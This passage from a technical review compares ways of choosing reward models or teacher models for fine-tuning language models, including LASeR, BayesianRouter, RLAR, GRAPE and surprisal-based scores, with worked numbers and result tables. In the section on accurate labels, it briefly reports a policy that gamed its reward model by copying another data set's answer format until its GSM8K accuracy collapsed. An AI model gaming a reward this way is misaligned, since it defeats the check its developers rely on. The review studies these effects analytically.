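Here π is the current policy, π_ref is a copy frozen at the end of the previous iteration, σ is the logistic function and m is the margin. On reasoning tasks, LASeR adds a likelihood term, the policy's surprisal per token on the preferred answer. Each iteration has many batches, and the main runs had ten iterations.

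The reward models are ordinary chat models, and each scores an answer by the total log-probability it assigns to the text. A high score therefore means that the answer is likely under the reward model. Every extra token lowers the total, so shorter answers score higher, other things being equal.

### What the DPO loss measures

At the start of an iteration, the policy and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of ln 2 (0.69), whatever its label. In the first batch, any difference in the credit that reward models receive must therefore come from the update itself.

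For a small step of plain gradient descent, this difference is easy to calculate. Let gᵢ be the gradient of ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻) for pair i, which is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to favour the preferred answer. Let ḡ be the average of these gradients over the batch. The step moves the parameters along ḡ, and the average loss falls by about

ηβ²|ḡ|²/4,

where η is the learning rate. The average gradient is long when the pairs pull the same way and short when they cancel out, so the pay depends on how consistent the labels are and how strongly each pair pulls. Reversing every label turns ḡ into −ḡ, which has the same length. To this approximation, a reward model and its exact opposite earn the same pay.

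To see what kind of supervisor this selection favors, suppose each pair pulls a single parameter, with equal strength, towards either shorter or longer answers.

| What the reward model prefers | Labels that favour the shorter answer | Fall in loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shorter answer | 100% | 1.00 |
| Always the longer answer | 0% | 1.00 |
| The correct answer, which is the shorter one 60% of the time | 60% | 0.04 |
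| Either answer at random | 50% | About 0 |

Real pairs affect billions of parameters, and a reward model that follows correctness will produce some agreement in other directions. The real gap should therefore be smaller, but a crude, uniform preference is still the easiest kind to learn.

After the first batch, the loss also depends on earlier updates, because the reference stays fixed throughout the iteration. One pass through the 6,750 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, takes about 422 batches. Suppose the earlier batches have moved the policy towards shorter answers. A new pair might then start with a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47 if the reward model ranks the shorter answer higher, or a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97 if it ranks the longer one higher. Selection by training loss therefore favours reward models whose labels agree with the earlier updates.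 This favours accuracy if the earlier labels were mostly right, but it also favours any bias they shared.

The bandit's reward depends on when the loss is measured. Nguyen and colleagues say they compute this reward after training on the batch, but they also describe it as the same training loss that updates the policy. Training programs usually record that loss just before the update. If LASeR's program does so, the DPO part of the bandit's reward is identical for every reward model in the first batch, and afterwards it depends entirely on how well the reward model agrees with earlier updates.

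#### A low loss can hide a wrong ranking

Nguyen and colleagues write that a lower DPO loss corresponds to a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, but this omits the reference model's own gap, which the formula subtracts. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 100 times the probability of the preferred one, and training reduces this ratio to 5. With β = 1, the margin is ln 20 and the loss is only 0.05, although the policy still favours the worse answer five to one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the set of such policies DPO's undesirable solution space. They prove that the gradient weakens as the policy gets closer to correcting its ranking, which makes the space hard to leave.

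Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when its loss is at most −ln σ(βc), where c is the log of the ratio by which the reference favours the rejected answer. In the example, this threshold is 0.01. If the reference had instead favoured the preferred answer 100 to 1, the policy would rank the pair correctly at any loss up to 4.6.

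They also followed real training runs and found that when a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

So a selector that used the DPO loss would favor a supervisor whose labels are easy for the policy to learn and fit the recent direction of training. The loss does not directly measure whether the reward model agrees with the policy, so the selector would not automatically favor a supervisor that repeats the policy's existing preferences.

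#### The likelihood term

The likelihood term is lower whenever the policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer, and it doesn't subtract a reference model's log-probability. Choosing a reward model by this term therefore directly favors one that prefers answers the policy is already likely to give.

Suppose one reward model picks typical answers, with a surprisal of 0.20 per token, and training on its labels leaves a DPO loss of 0.66. Another picks less typical answers, with a surprisal of 0.35, but the policy learns more from its labels, which leave a DPO loss of 0.60. The total losses are 0.86 and 0.95, so the bandit gets a higher reward for choosing the first model, even though the policy learned less from it.

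This effect is stronger because each reward model gives higher scores to text it assigns a higher probability. The reward model whose probabilities are closest to the policy's therefore tends to choose answers with low surprisal under the policy. As a result, on reasoning tasks, the signal LASeR uses to select reward models fairly directly favors supervisors that resemble the policy.

### Are easy labels better labels?

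Nguyen and colleagues interpret the signal more favourably. They argue that a low loss indicates that a reward model's rankings are informative and consistent, and that a policy already trained on good answers has some ability to tell good from bad. As evidence, they compared the log-probabilities that Llama-3-8B gives to the better and worse answers in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The differences centred near zero, with a slight skew towards the better answer.

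The part about consistency is right, since random labels cancel out, unlike consistently wrong ones. The evidence about the policy's ability is weak, because a learner that is right only slightly more than half the time provides very little information about which supervisor is accurate.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO to adopt stated views learn faster when the preferred and rejected statements are easier to tell apart. Of the five behaviours tested, "subscribes to average utilitarianism" was the hardest to distinguish and "subscribes to Buddhism" the easiest. A bandit algorithm rewarded for low training loss would therefore favour a supervisor who taught Buddhism over one who taught average utilitarianism, regardless of the merits of either view.

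*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), which introduced Selective DPO, provides better evidence for favouring easy labels. Dropping overly difficult pairs made the policy's implicit rewards more accurate on test examples, with larger margins, than ordinary DPO did. Difficult pairs may often be mislabelled, or they may be beyond the learner's ability. A further experiment suggests that ability matters, because a 7-billion-parameter model did worse when its examples were ordered using 3-billion-parameter models. If difficulty came mainly from wrong labels, the smaller models' ranking should have worked almost as well. Selective DPO chooses among pairs, so these results do not show that a whole reward model should be used more because its labels are easy.

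### What LASeR achieved

The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require several facts) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

| How the training labels were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model, only human-written answers | 71.83% |
| LASeR, with the bandit paid by accuracy | 73.87% |
| A random reward model for each batch | 74.74% |
| Each reward model in a fixed order | 74.95% |
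| The best single reward model in hindsight (Qwen) | 75.13% |
| The pairs on which all four models agreed most | 75.41% |
| LASeR, with the bandit paid by the loss | 76.32% |

LASeR beat random choice by 1.58 percentage points, even though the random runs continued for 25 iterations because they converged more slowly. It beat the best single reward model, Qwen, by 1.19 points. A developer would not have known in advance that Qwen was the best, because Zephyr ranked higher on the leaderboard.

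LASeR's lead of 1.19 points is unlikely to be due to luck in training, since its results varied by less than 0.3 points on each test over five training runs. It is harder to rule out luck in the choice of test questions. StrategyQA had 556 test questions and GSM8K had 1,000. If two models made independent errors, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 1 point. The actual standard error should be smaller because the models answer the same questions, but the lead is still modest.

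The results on WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts, are stronger evidence that the loss contains useful information. In this experiment, the bandit's reward was based on the DPO loss alone, and each batch held prompts of one category. For creative writing, the bandit used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen, which does badly on the chat part of RewardBench. For mathematics, it used Qwen about half the time. These choices fit the models' known strengths, although the bandit's reward did not include RewardBench scores. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, LASeR's policy won 78% of the time against a policy trained with randomly chosen reward models and 56% against one trained with Zephyr alone.

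Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the reasoning experiments with different training losses, each of which also served as the bandit's pay.

| Training loss and pay | Fixed order | LASeR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | 73.32% | 75.71% | 2.39 |
| DPO only | 73.53% | 75.22% | 1.69 |
| Both | 74.95% | 76.32% | 1.37 |
| KTO, another preference loss | 75.24% | 75.66% | 0.42 |

The gain was largest when the bandit was rewarded only for how familiar the preferred answers were. This is not very surprising, because the policy already scored between 66% and 80% on the three tests before training on preferences. Its most typical answers were usually right, so favoring familiar answers would often mean favoring correct ones. The risk is on questions where its typical answer is wrong. An overall average doesn't show whether performance on those questions improved or declined, but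 a developer could find out by scoring them separately.

#### Why did paying for accuracy do worse?

On reasoning tasks the correct answers are known, so Nguyen and colleagues could also reward the bandit for accurate labels. For each pair, the reward was the accuracy of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The average fell to 73.87%, below random choice. Taken at face value, this would mean that the policy's loss is a better guide for choosing a supervisor than the accuracy of the supervisor's labels.

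The coarseness of the bandit's reward may be part of the reason. On one pair, the reward can only be −1, 0 or 1, and if the policy is right 70% of the time, the reward is 0 for 58% of pairs because both answers are right or both are wrong. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), which used a bandit to choose how to rewrite queries, found that a nearly binary reward hurt exploration. But LASeR averages over the 160 pairs in a batch, which should make the reward much more graded.

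Accurate labels may also be poor training data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, but *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its scores significantly degraded the fine-tuned models in early experiments, so the project used a judge model with a lower benchmark score. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a mixture of tasks with the same reward model, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, accuracy fell to zero, because the policy learned to present its answers in the format of a different data set and the reward model failed to penalise this. These cases show that benchmark accuracy isn't enough for choosing a reward model, but they don't favour choosing by the policy's loss either, since a policy quickly learns a uniform change of format.

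With accuracy as the bandit's reward, LASeR reached 65.46% on MMLU. Training on any one of the four reward models gave at least 65.74%, and training on none gave 65.66%. Even a bandit that always picked the worst reward model should have done slightly better. Something other than the choice of reward model probably went wrong in that run, perhaps in how the bandit or the training handled the new reward. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the loss is a better signal than accuracy.

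#### Random noise and shared bias

Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the reward models' scores to test whether LASeR copes with unreliable ones. At a standard deviation of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 percentage points on GSM8K and the fixed order lost 1.6. A version of LASeR using Exp3, a bandit algorithm designed for adversarial conditions, lost only 0.26. The noise may have been mild, because the scores are log-probabilities of whole answers, which can differ by many units. Unless the program rescaled the scores first, the noise would reverse only comparisons between answers with very close scores.

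Gaussian noise reverses labels independently, so it is the easy case for LASeR, as it is for small-loss selection. A reward model that consistently scores confident-sounding answers higher makes systematic errors, which the policy can learn as fast as correct labels, and faster if it already writes that way. The noise test therefore doesn't show how LASeR handles a bias that the policy and the reward model share.

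Citing self-preference, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit could spuriously favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. In the main experiments, the policy was Llama-3 and none of the reward models was built on it. Two further experiments did include a related model. One trained Mistral-7B with a pool that included Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and the other trained Qwen2.5-32B with a pool that included a judge built on the same model. LASeR still beat the best single reward model in both, so any favouritism did not cancel its advantage. Counting how often the bandit picked the related model, and how often that choice was right, would test the warning directly.

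### Adding human judgments

Wu and Lu built BayesianRouter (ICLR 2026) to correct several weaknesses in LASeR. It chooses a reward model for each pair of answers instead of for each batch, and combines two sources of information.

Before policy training, a small language model called the offline router learns from 50,402 human-labelled pairs, each with a record of which reward models agreed with the label. It learns to predict which reward model is most reliable on a new pair, and it never uses the policy's loss.

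During training, an online router estimates the reward it gets from choosing each reward model and tracks its uncertainty about each estimate. For every pair, it uses Thompson sampling, drawing a random value from each model's range of plausible rewards and picking the model with the highest value. The router's reward is still based on the negative DPO loss, but the program first subtracts the loss from the batch average. This removes some of the effect of easy and hard batches, which LASeR can misattribute to the quality of a reward model.

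The offline router supplies the online router's starting estimates. The settings give these estimates as much weight as about 50 observations of the router's reward in any one direction of the context, so human judgments dominate early in training and the loss gradually adjusts the estimates.

#### How LinUCB can get stuck

Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often collapsed to a single reward model after a few batches. They suspect that the contexts were too similar and that there were too few observations of each model.

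The scale of the bandit's reward may contribute to its settling on one reward model. After rescaling, the reward is never negative and is typically around 0.5. Suppose that all contexts are the same vector of length 1 and that every estimate starts at zero. After n batches with one reward model, that model's score is 0.5n/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1), while an untried model's score stays at α. If α is 0.3, the first model tried has a score of 0.46 after one batch and approaches 0.5, so the bandit never tries another. That model's labels would then shape the policy whose loss determines all the bandit's later rewards. If α is 1, the first model's score is 0.96 after one batch, so the bandit tries another.

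This does not happen in every run. Nguyen and colleagues found that use of the reward models varied on WildChat, where batches from different categories gave the bandit clearly different contexts.

#### LASeR in a new test

Wu and Lu tested both methods with a different Llama-3 policy and four newer reward models. AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended prompts, and a judge compares the trained policy's answers with those of its starting version.

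| How the reward model is chosen | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.39 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, loss only | 60.99 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Best single model for each test | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 61.61 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, both | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

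LASeR scored higher than random choice but lower than the best single model on all four tests. On a fifth test, MT-Bench, it scored slightly lower than random choice, but the gap was equivalent to one of the 80 prompts. Most of the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to mean much individually. With 1,319 test questions, each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

This result is less favourable to LASeR than the one in its own paper. Wu and Lu trained for a single pass through the data, compared with ten iterations in the original, so the bandit had less time to learn. They also had an interest in their own method doing better. But the order of the rows is consistent, with the loss alone doing better than chance and human labels doing better than the loss.

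### How much information does the loss contain?

Labelling accuracy is unknown in a live run, so Wu and Lu measured it by replaying 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2 with known human labels. The router chose a reward model for each pair, the policy trained on that model's label, and they counted how often the label was right. They kept only pairs that at least one reward model labelled correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%.

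| How the reward model is chosen | Correct labels | Additional correct labels compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 84.48% | 0 |
| LASeR | 85.54% | 31 |
| Majority vote of all four models | 85.64% | 34 |
| BayesianRouter, loss only | 85.68% | 35 |
| Best single model | 87.65% | 93 |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 87.92% | 101 |
| BayesianRouter, both | 88.23% | 110 |

Random choice left 15.52 percentage points of room for improvement. The loss-driven router gained 1.20 of those points, or about 8%. The human-trained router gained 22% of them, and the two together gained 24%.

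An even simpler rule would have done better than choosing by loss. One of the four reward models was clearly the weakest, with an accuracy of 77.61%, and a router that never used it and chose at random among the other three would have averaged 86.29%. The loss-driven router averaged slightly less over the whole run. Part of the shortfall must come from the time it took to learn, since 2,939 pairs make only about 46 batches of the usual size and the early choices were close to random. With more data, it might have avoided the weakest model more reliably.

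On unfamiliar data, the human-trained router beat the best single model by only 8 pairs. Its lead was far larger on new pairs from one of the data sets it had trained on, at 90.31% compared with 81.43%. Most of its benefit on unfamiliar data therefore came from identifying which model was good overall, which a developer could also do with a modest sample of trusted labels.

Wu and Lu then tried a way of rewarding the router that takes more compute. They computed the loss under every reward model's label for the same pair, and gave the router a reward of 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average and 0 otherwise. Without the offline router, labelling accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.72%. Wu and Lu attribute the improvement to comparing the models on the same pair, which removes the effect of the pair's difficulty.

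Each pair has only two possible labels, and the one that gives a policy the lower loss is the one that matches the direction in which the policy has moved since training began. A reward model therefore scores 1 if its label matches that direction or if all the reward models agree. The policy moved in that direction because of the labels it had already received. These were about 85% correct, so agreement with them was useful evidence. If they had shared a systematic error, the same scoring would have favoured reward models that repeated it, and this risk grows when the selection continues over many rounds.

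The replay is a fair test of labelling accuracy, but its answers came from a benchmark rather than from the policy. It therefore couldn't test what happens when reward models approve the policy's characteristic mistakes, which matters in live training. The loss signal could be less useful in that case.

However, the loss contributed more in live training than the replay suggested. Adding it to the human-trained router gave only 9 more correct labels in the replay, but in the main experiments it raised the AlpacaEval-2 score from 61.61 to 63.23 and GSM8K accuracy from 74.68% to 75.66%. Wu and Lu attribute this to the online router's ability to adapt as the policy's answers change. Another explanation is that the loss may select labels that are easier to learn from but no more accurate. The published comparisons don't separate these explanations.

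### Choosing from descriptions of the reward models

RLAR (2026) uses a large language model agent, rather than the policy's loss, to choose the reward model. The agent reads the prompt, the answers and a description of each available reward model, then picks the one that seems most suitable. If none is suitable, it can search online for another or write a program to check the answer.

Feng and colleagues tested the choice of reward model separately on 400 items from RewardBench 2, using 50 reward models from its leaderboard. A reward model passed an item if it clearly preferred the right answer to three wrong ones. Random choice gave a pass rate of 78.39%, and the best single model scored 87.19%. Choices made by a GPT-5.1 agent reached 90.44%, while perfect choices would have reached 93.47%. The agent gained about 80% of the available improvement over random choice, but it beat the best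 single model by only about 13 items.

This result can't be compared directly with BayesianRouter's 24%. The pool was much larger and included much weaker models, so avoiding them helped more. Averaging the scores of all 50 models passed only 51.51% of the items. GPT-5.1 is also far more capable than the reward models it chose among. Since it could read the answers, it may sometimes have worked out which was right and then picked a reward model likely to agree.

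Training with RLAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 37.8 to 41.7 over a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat. Using GPT-5 directly as the judge gave 39.9 and needed about five times as many tokens from the paid model. Choosing among RLAR's reward tools at random lowered the results on almost every test, so the selection mattered. Some of the gain, however, came from the checking programs.

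This kind of selector has no built-in reason to favour a reward model that the policy already agrees with. Its choice depends on the agent's judgment and on descriptions that the reward models' developers write. Feng and colleagues found that some descriptions made outdated claims that a reward model was the best available, and they warn that a misleading description could manipulate the choice.

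## Do students learn more from teachers whose answers they already find likely?

A selector can measure how familiar a teacher's text is to the student by running it through the student once and computing the surprisal. But low surprisal, like any low loss, produces only a small update to the student, so a developer needs some reason to prefer familiar text.

### The case for familiar answers

Pretraining on vast amounts of varied text gives a model broad abilities, while fine-tuning uses far fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on answers written in an unfamiliar way can distort what the model learned in pretraining, so that it loses skills or learns accidental patterns. Their method, GRAPE, therefore trains the student on the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability. GRAPE compares only answers to the same instruction, so it doesn't favour easy instructions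 over hard ones.

A controlled experiment used about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic, with new solutions from six models, and included only solutions whose answers passed a check. The table gives each student's average score on coding and mathematics tests after training.

| Student | Original data set | Answers from the strongest model, Llama-3.1-405B | Three times as many answers, chosen at random | GRAPE |
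|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training with GRAPE beat training on the strongest model's answers by 13.8 points for the Qwen student and by 3 to 5 points for the others. Most of the Qwen gain came from mathematics. On written solutions to the MATH problems, Qwen scored 31.5 after training on the 405-billion-parameter model's answers, 51.0 after training on the original data and 56.4 with GRAPE. This fits the explanation about forgetting, because the strongest model's answers seem to have disrupted skills that the other two data sets left intact.

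A second experiment used answers from published training sets, with no further check. These answers were already decent, since those from preference data had all won a comparison. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the most probable answers, 32.8 on random ones and 30.8 on the least probable. Mistral and Qwen students showed the same order.

Familiarity alone does not make the best training data. Zhang and colleagues trained students on solutions from an already trained copy of the same base model, which should be close to the student's own text. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 29.4, from 36.8 with the original data, and two other students fell by 4 to 5 points. The researchers attribute the drops to a loss of diversity in the solutions. GRAPE's success therefore depends on a pool of answers from other models, most of them much stronger than the student.

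### Where the rule breaks

*The Signal is in the Steps* tested the same rule on long mathematical solutions. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an average accuracy of 0.353 before training. The researchers divided one teacher's solutions into thirds by how likely the student found them. Accuracy was 0.292 after training on the least likely third, 0.338 after the middle third and 0.368 after the most likely third, so only the most likely third improved the student's accuracy. Solutions from a second teacher, QwQ-32B, produced the same pattern.

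The rule failed when the researchers compared three teachers with different styles, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, whose solutions could exceed 12,000 tokens. Students of two sizes assigned the highest likelihood to Qwen3-32B's solutions but learned the least from them and the most from QwQ-32B's. Three teachers are too few to show that the rule generally reverses, so the researchers also mixed the solutions and chose one for each of 817 problems.

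| How the solution was chosen | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.353 | 0.445 |
| At random | 0.407 | 0.651 |
| Most likely as a whole | 0.412 | 0.632 |
| Most likely step by step | 0.440 | 0.726 |

The shortfall of 0.019 against random choice is small. Four more correct answers on AIME 2025, one of the seven tests, would close it, because that test has only 30 questions. The advantage of step-by-step scoring is much larger, but most of it could come from picking the best teacher more often, since training the 32B student on QwQ-32B's solutions alone gave 0.719.

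#### Scoring each step

Step-by-step scoring uses a language model to split each solution into steps. It then computes the average log-probability of the tokens in each step, given the problem and only the few steps just before it. The solution's score is the unweighted average of its step scores, so long and short steps count equally.

Suppose a wordy solution has a 90-token introduction with a surprisal of 0.2 per token and a 10-token key step with a surprisal of 2.0 per token. A concise solution has a 10-token introduction at 0.2 and a 10-token key step at 1.0. Averaging over tokens gives 0.38 for the wordy solution and 0.60 for the concise one, so the wordy solution looks more familiar even though the student finds its key step more surprising. Averaging over steps gives 1.10 for the wordy solution and 0.60 for the concise one, so the concise solution looks more familiar.

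The short context is there to limit the effect of repetition. Given the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the student assigned a probability of 4.9% to the first "3" and 97.7% to the second, because it could copy the second from the first. The average surprisal of the two is about 1.5. Three more repetitions, each as predictable as the second "3", would lower the average to 0.6, so a mistake looks more familiar each time the solution repeats it. With a short context, the student can't copy from far back, though a later step that follows correctly from an early mistake can still score well.

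The 32B student had lower training loss but also lower final accuracy when trained on the solutions that were most likely as a whole than when trained on those chosen step by step. A selector rewarded for low training loss, as in LASeR, would have chosen the worse data.

### Surprising but plausible text

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* covers many more teacher-student pairs. Eleven teachers each solved 5,000 mathematics problems, and five students trained separately on each teacher's solutions. Lower surprisal tended to go with higher accuracy after training, and the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.49. Shortening the context raised this only to 0.51. This change only partly tests step-by-step scoring, because the score still averaged over tokens, which gave long steps more weight.

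The best teachers wrote solutions with moderate surprisal. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, solutions from Magistral-Small had a surprisal of 0.55 and led to an accuracy of 47.6%. Those from Qwen3-8B had a surprisal of 0.65 and led to 52.0%, while those from GPT-OSS-20B had 1.36 and led to 42.7%. The researchers concluded that good training text should surprise the student but still be something it might have written.

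Their score, the rank–surprisal ratio, combines surprisal with each token's rank, its position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least likely:

ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal,

where both sums run over the tokens of the solution. Lower is better. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top if the student is unsure what comes next. Consider three kinds of token:

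- a predictable one, ranked first with a probability of 0.95 and a surprisal of 0.05
- a plausible alternative, ranked second with a probability of 0.15 and a surprisal of 1.90
- a foreign one, ranked 200th with a probability of 0.0005 and a surprisal of 7.60

| Twelve-token passage | Sum of capped ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictable | 12 | 0.62 | 19.5 |
| Ten predictable, two plausible alternatives | 14 | 4.31 | 3.3 |
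| Ten predictable, two foreign | 210 | 15.71 | 13.4 |

Minimising surprisal selects the first passage, from which the student would learn almost nothing, whereas the ratio selects the passage with plausible alternatives.

Across the eleven teachers, the ratio's correlation with later accuracy averaged 0.86. The researchers then used different rules to choose two of six teachers for each student.

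| How the teachers were chosen | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.3 |
| Lowest surprisal | 45.6 |
| Largest teacher | 45.7 |
| Lowest rank–surprisal ratio | 48.3 |
| Best possible choice | 48.7 |

Choosing by surprisal was barely better than choosing at random. When each rule had to choose one of 33 solutions to every problem, random choice averaged 44.0, lowest surprisal 45.1 and the ratio 51.3.

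The ratio's advantage depends partly on its settings. Capping ranks at 50 instead of 100 lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.70, still well above surprisal's 0.49.

#### Using gradients instead of loss

Panigrahi and colleagues developed a score called GRACE, which looks at the direction of the student's gradients as well as their size. It divides the problems into ten groups and computes

GRACE = average over groups i of Tr(Σ̂₋ᵢ⁻¹ Σᵢ).

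Here Σᵢ is a matrix that records the size and direction of the gradients in group i. Σ̂₋ᵢ records only the directions of the gradients in the other nine groups, plus a small constant for stability, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Again, a lower score is better. The formula penalises gradients in directions that the rest of the data rarely supports, because the student is likely to memorise a lesson that only a few examples support rather than learn anything general from it. If 90% of the other groups' gradient lies along one direction and 10% along another, a squared gradient of 1 adds about 1.1 to the score in the common direction and 10 in the rare one.

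They tested GRACE on a one-billion-parameter Llama student and 15 teachers, each writing solutions to school mathematics problems at several levels of randomness. GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's later accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the student's loss and 0.11 for the teacher's own accuracy. Choosing a teacher by GRACE left the student 0.3 percentage points below the best achievable result, compared with 5.4 points when choosing by loss and 7.7 points when choosing the most accurate teacher. The student also learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher, so sharing a model family did not guarantee a good match.

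GRACE did much worse in the study of eleven teachers, where its correlation averaged 0.59 and the teachers it chose gave a result of 45.6, the same as choosing by lowest surprisal. Panigrahi and colleagues had used teachers that write short solutions, while the later study used long ones. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that a teacher who repeats itself can get a misleadingly good score, because repetition makes text predictable and shrinks the gradients. Since GRACE's correlation fell so far in another group's experiment, the rank–surprisal ratio's 0.86 could also fall with different teachers or subjects.

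### Familiar to this student, or to any model?

In the test with six teachers, the lowest-surprisal rule ranked Magistral-Small first and Nemotron-Super second for all five students. If the rule measured how well a teacher suits a particular student, the rankings should have differed between a 3-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter one. Some text is easy for any language model to predict, which may explain why they didn't.

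In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of four candidate teachers each of 19 students had trained on. Only 2 students found their own teacher's text the most likely, fewer than the 5 or so expected by chance. The researchers then measured how much more likely each student found each candidate's text than an earlier or related model did, and this identified the right teacher for all 19.

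The rank–surprisal ratio isn't entirely specific to each student either. When the researchers used Qwen3-14B to compute it for every student, its correlation with the students' results fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. Much of what it measures must be some quality of the teachers' text that helps all five students.

A selector may therefore not need the student's loss. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reuse the answers that a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning. The training program has already checked these answers and saved the probability that the teacher gave each one. For each problem, their method picks the correct answer to which the teacher gave the highest probability, assuming that the student would rank the answers similarly. The teacher's and student's rankings agreed most for students from the teacher's own model family and least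 for Gemma-2-2B.

In ordinary imitation training on mathematics, choosing among correct answers by the teacher's probabilities scored about 1.5 points higher on average than choosing one at random. GRAPE, which uses the student's own probabilities, gained about one point more. On coding tasks, the two methods did equally well. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they suggest that much of GRAPE's benefit comes from choosing answers to which many models give high probability.

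The student's familiarity with the answers mattered more for Gemma-2-2B, whose ranking agreed least with the teacher's. For this student, imitation training on answers chosen by GRAPE beat Tiwari and colleagues' full method by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 with another. Gemma also learned almost nothing from preference pairs at first, scoring 4.3% on a mathematics test. A round of imitation on easy problems before the preference training raised this to 17.1%. A student that differs this much from its teacher apparently needs to become familiar with the teacher's way of writing before it can learn which answers are better.

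### When the most distant teacher helps most

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Its teachers are seven copies of the student that can see some or all of a reference solution, such as the first half or a random three quarters. All of them see the final answer. The student writes its own solution, and the method, MTA-OPSD, picks a teacher for each token:

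1. Each teacher votes for the student's token if it gives that token a higher probability than the student did, and against it otherwise.
2. The method keeps the teachers on the majority side.
3. Among these, it picks the one whose predictions differ most from the student's, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities.

The researchers based this rule on an experiment without training. The student began a solution, a teacher wrote the next 64 to 256 tokens, and the student finished it. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, help from the most distant teacher in the majority raised accuracy by 2.42 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for the nearest. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the gains were 2.78 and 1.21 points. A teacher that already had the final answer may have steered the student towards it, so the experiment is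 weak evidence about what the student would learn.

Their training results are more informative. The smaller student averaged 51.1 on three mathematics competitions before training.

| | Nearest teacher | Random teacher | Most distant teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a majority vote | 53.3 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Without a vote | not tested | 53.6 | 52.9 |

The vote made the largest difference. After it, the most distant teacher was only 0.4 points better than a random one, and without it, choosing a distant teacher was slightly harmful. A gap of 0.4 means little because each score comes from whichever of several checkpoints did best on the test questions. Always using the teacher that saw the first three quarters of the solution scored 56.2. The nearest teacher did worst after the vote, by more than 3 points, which is the clearest finding about distance.

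This is compatible with GRAPE's results because distance means something different in the two experiments. GRAPE compares correct answers from different models, so a distant answer often just uses wording or a method unfamiliar to the student. In MTA-OPSD, the teachers are the same model as the student and differ only in the information they are given about the solution, so a teacher's distance is more likely to come from extra information that changes what to write next. Neither result would necessarily hold if the supervisors could be wrong about the final answer.

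### What the correctness filter does

A correctness filter removes answers that fail a check, usually against an answer key. After filtering, a preference for familiar text can only affect how the student learns to reach a right answer. Without a filter, the same preference can lead to choosing a wrong answer because the student already finds it likely.

Suppose a developer has five candidate answers to each of 100 questions, four right and one wrong. Picking at random gives 80 right answers on average. Suppose also that on 30 of the questions, the wrong answer is the student's own mistake and the one the student finds most likely. Picking the answer the student finds most likely then gives at most 70 right answers, and the errors on those 30 questions all confirm what the student already believed. If a filter first removes the wrong answers, all 100 picks are right, and the picks on those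 30 questions correct the student's mistakes.

The proportion of long solutions that are correct seems to change much less than this. In the study of eleven teachers, about 82% of the solutions had verifiably correct answers, compared with 81% of those selected by the rank–surprisal ratio. Discarding wrong solutions wherever a correct one was available did not help the students, whose average accuracy went from 51.3 to 50.7. Panigrahi and colleagues also trained their students on unfiltered solutions and found that filtering made no significant difference.

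*Shape of Thought* (2025) provides a harsher test because some of its students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers. The table gives average accuracy for two students. The model-written solutions come from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Student and training solutions | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown |
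|---|---|---|---|
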